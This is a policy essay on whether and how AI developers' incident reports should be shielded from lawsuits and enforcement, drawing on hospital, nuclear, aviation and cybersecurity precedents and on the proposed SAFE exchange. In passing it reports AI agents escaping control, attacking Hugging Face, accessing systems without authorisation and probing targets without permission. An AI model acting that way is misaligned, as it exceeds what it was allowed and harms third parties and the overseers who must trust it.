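CIRCIA is poorly suited to incidents involving escaped AI agents because it treats the reporting company as the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have reported this voluntarily, and PolicyRisk, a site that reproduces federal statutes, summarises the Act as giving voluntary reports the same protections as mandatory ones. But the Act also lets federal officials use reports to investigate and prosecute offences arising from an incident. This poses little risk to a company reporting an attack by someone else. However,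 a developer that reports on its own agents could be helping officials to investigate the developer itself, even if they could not use the report in court.

### The privilege for patient-safety work

American hospitals have stronger protection against private lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect accounts of errors in an internal system and send them to a patient safety organisation, which analyses them and helps the hospital prevent repeats. The federal health department lists these organisations and does not allow regulators to become one.

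The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product". Neither plaintiffs nor licensing boards trying to discipline a doctor can obtain it or use it as evidence. A criminal court can get it only if a judge examines it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material in breach of the rules can be fined.

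The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or anything the hospital keeps separately from the safety system. A patient's lawyer can still read the chart and question the nurse under oath. The privilege would not have protected RaDonda Vaught's recorded interview with state investigators, because it took place outside such a system.

Hospitals have also lost protection for records that state law requires them to keep. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a Florida hospital, her family asked for its records of adverse incidents, which patients have had a right to see under the state constitution since a 2004 vote. The hospital handed over some documents but claimed the federal privilege for others. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that documents the state required could not be patient safety work product. Kentucky's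 highest court had ruled in 2014 that the privilege did not cover incident reports required by state regulations.

These rulings suggest that mandatory reporting can conflict with protected learning. If a privilege covers only voluntary analysis, every new reporting duty may reduce the amount of analysis it covers. A legislature that requires AI developers to write an after-action report would need to specify whether the report is protected, or judges would have to decide later.

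### Two rulings on candour

Without a clear statute, a reporter has to persuade a judge that disclosure would make people less candid. Judges in two American cases responded very differently to this argument.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, wrote safety reports using candid comments from plant staff. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC not release them without its consent. An anti-nuclear group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold them. The court held that commercial information given voluntarily was confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

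The court reasoned that the government needs people to keep volunteering information. The anti-nuclear group replied that the NRC could have forced the institute to hand over the reports, but the court did not think the freedom of information law obliged an agency to use that power. Plant staff might also have been less frank in a document they knew the NRC could demand.

This decision kept the reports from the public, but the NRC could still act on them. Its distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports now matters less, because in 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a similar confidentiality test for commercial information in general. An AI developer that reported a near miss to NIST could use these rulings to argue against public release, but not to stop another agency from using the report.

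*University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) began when Rosalie Tung, a business professor, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the university had denied her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The EEOC subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university argued that academics would stop writing honest assessments if investigators could read them.

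The Supreme Court unanimously ordered the university to comply. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others might support their judgements with more specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. It also noted that the files might contain the only evidence of discrimination, and that Congress had not created a privilege when it extended the law to universities.

Neither court had good data on what people would write after its decision. Differences between the cases could also justify the different results. The nuclear institute could have stopped sending its reports to the NRC, whereas a university still has to decide whom to promote. The academics were also assessing someone else, unlike an engineer describing their own error. But a developer that asked a federal judge to keep its internal reviews from an investigator would probably need a statute to support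 its request, because under the 1990 decision, a prediction that disclosure would make people less candid is a weak argument on its own.

### Negligence and the people harmed

The Charles family's case shows that protecting a hospital's analysis from use in court may hide negligence and leave a patient without compensation if that analysis contains the clearest account of the hospital's mistakes. A business that an AI agent attacked could be left without compensation in the same way.

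Protecting reports from enforcement could also weaken deterrence. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. If so, the reporting duties prevented harm partly because companies feared the attorney general, which is an argument for keeping some reports open to enforcement.

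Supporters of protection usually reply that it should exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, as the American and Danish aviation rules do in different ways. Victims of serious wrongdoing could then still sue. But the boundary has to be reasonably clear in advance. OpenAI's engineers might have regarded a test of advanced hacking as a normal precaution, while an attorney general might call the same test reckless. A developer that could not predict how the test would be judged would have little reason to rely on the protection, particularly for the serious incidents that regulators most want to hear about.

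The law can also protect a report without protecting the facts in it. Congress did this for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the board's own accident reports, which include its findings on probable cause, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports.

Protecting analysis but not facts would give AI developers less protection than it gives pilots. A pilot's report may be the only record of what the pilot was thinking, but an AI agent's logs can show what it did and sometimes how it reasoned. If litigants can still get the logs, the protection covers little more than the company's explanation of why its safeguards failed and what the company should change. That explanation is still worth protecting because it is easy to leave unwritten, and a regulator that can order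 a company to keep logs can't order an engineer to volunteer a frank opinion.

Access to the facts is useful only to people who know that something happened. If an AI agent quietly copies a company's database, the company may never ask for the logs. A law that protects incident reports could separately require developers to notify anyone affected. Even then, a victim might lose a case that depended on an engineer's written warning if that warning was part of a protected review.

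Lawmakers can also withdraw protection from companies that report late, so that a company cannot hide an incident until discovery seems likely and then claim immunity. This does nothing about companies that avoid looking for incidents, and it can be hard to prove when a company learned of one.

It is harder to decide whether protection should also cover evidence that officials find by using a report. The reporter gains little if it doesn't, but covering that evidence could make officials lose a case they would otherwise have won. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 under a promise that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him, directly or indirectly. A jury later convicted him over the Iran-Contra affair. In 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses, and the prosecutor eventually dropped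 the case. An AI law with equally strong protection could stop a state from punishing a reckless developer if the state could not prove that its witnesses had never seen the developer's report.

### GovAI's safe harbours and independent investigations

AI policy researchers have tried to combine protection with closer scrutiny. In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI proposed changes to American state and European reporting rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The proposals would also make near-miss reports mandatory, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.

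The attack on Hugging Face shows why Kara wants wider duties. California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

Under a safe harbour, a company may confess to only part of an incident and still keep its immunity. Independent investigators would address this weakness. Kara also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Both would make discovery depend less on what a company chose to report. Better tracing in particular would help victims and outside researchers, and in the economic models, detection by outsiders encourages companies to report without discouraging them from looking for incidents. Preserved data could discourage companies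 from looking if prosecutors could read it all, although a company that must keep its logs can't avoid liability by deleting them.

Mandatory reporting of near misses would be the hardest part to enforce. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree these systems should not punish people who report themselves. An unreported near miss leaves no injured party to complain, so a developer that ignored the duty would face little risk. The duty could also produce many trivial reports. But under a purely voluntary system, companies can choose which near misses to reveal, and they are likely to choose the least embarrassing. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to report a short, specific list of near misses, bar the use of those reports in enforcement, and punish only failures to report.

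The safe harbour would also need to cover what the independent investigators write. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access, and California then used METR's figures in its lawsuit. A developer whose own report was protected would gain little if an attorney general could quote the investigators instead. The NTSB's rules on its accident reports are one possible model.

Unless Congress took part, a state pilot could test only partial protection for developers who report incidents, because no state can bind another state's attorney general or a federal prosecutor. Legislators would also have to guarantee that reports made during the pilot stayed protected after it ended, or developers would probably not report the worst incidents.

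Two proposals from 2024 contain related ideas. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from their participation, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. If the scheme began as voluntary, developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. The deposit would make withdrawal expensive, although a company that expected trouble might never join. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, along with an independent investigation agency. This resembles Wei and Heim's advice to run separate systems, but adds an investigator to establish what happened.

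### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would share incidents with one another. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as confidential and focused on learning instead of blame or enforcement. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the plan through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations.

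According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would have to report an AI system that accessed somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report some near misses. Mistaking a real system for a simulated one would not excuse a member from reporting, so Anthropic would probably have had to report its visa applications if it had been a member.

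Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days if appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would keep the agent's prompts, recorded actions and permissions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder.

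Early notice to affected organisations partly answers the objection about redress, because victims would learn that they had grounds to investigate. It would also make a member's legal risk more immediate. SAFE offers no safe harbour, so a victim could sue, and a court could order the member or SAFE to produce the confidential report. The 2015 cybersecurity law would probably protect only some of the technical data.

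Supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". This is modest evidence, since Nvidia helped write the plan and the people it consulted had not yet had to report anything. Security firms are also used to sharing what attackers did to them or their customers, whereas SAFE asks members to reveal what their own agents did to others.

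In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be SAFE's most valuable reports because nobody normally publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. Members could also withhold these reports with the least risk.

In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina objects that SAFE copies the confidentiality of NASA's reporting system without having a public body like NASA to run it. The draft calls for neutral governance that no single vendor controls, but participating organisations would run the system and governments would only observe. Accascina wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute lessons, without access to confidential reports. By default, reports should stay confidential and lessons should be made public, and the company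 involved should not have the final say on publication. According to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE's draft allows publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could cite legal constraints to delay almost any publication.

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would struggle to persuade the public to give AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. Flores also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place even if its pilot says nothing. An oversight body that relied on voluntary reports couldn't see inside an AI company in the same way, so it would have little leverage over one that kept quiet.

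SAFE's membership is also a limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, did not belong to the alliance in August. Companies that build products on other firms' models could still report useful failures, but they would rarely know what happened during the model's training or internal testing, and SAFE could not make the developer explain it. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment.

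### The Frontier Model Forum's case for separate channels

The largest developers already have their own information-sharing agreement, signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping such sharing separate from reporting to the government. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions so that everyone can prevent future problems, while incident reporting is usually a one-way notice that the law requires after a defined event. The Forum expects that companies would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting duties.

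Under the agreement, members may use each other's information for purposes such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting threats, but not to build a more competitive product. This restriction addresses commercial fears, which a promise from a regulator would not. But the agreement is a private contract, so it does not bind courts or attorneys general.

The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any specific cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share serious failures or mainly exchange information about malicious users.

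The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that reporting laws would chiefly affect. They would benefit if lawmakers followed the Forum's advice to define incidents narrowly and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it, since Wei and Heim also conclude that learning and accountability usually need separate systems. They also warn that setting the reporting threshold too low can flood the recipient with unhelpful reports.

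But vague definitions can also help companies. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to give the US road safety regulator. Some denied that a problem was related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for that problem. A precise list of reportable events would meet the Forum's demand for clarity, but it would not have to be short.

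Lawmakers could also separate the channels in either of two ways. They could specify that telling the Forum about an event does not by itself create a duty to report it to the government, which would protect open discussion with little harm to the public. Or they could excuse a company from reporting an event because it had already told its competitors, which would let developers use the Forum to keep serious incidents from regulators. A law could do the first without the second by basing the duty to report on what happened, regardless of whom else the company had told.
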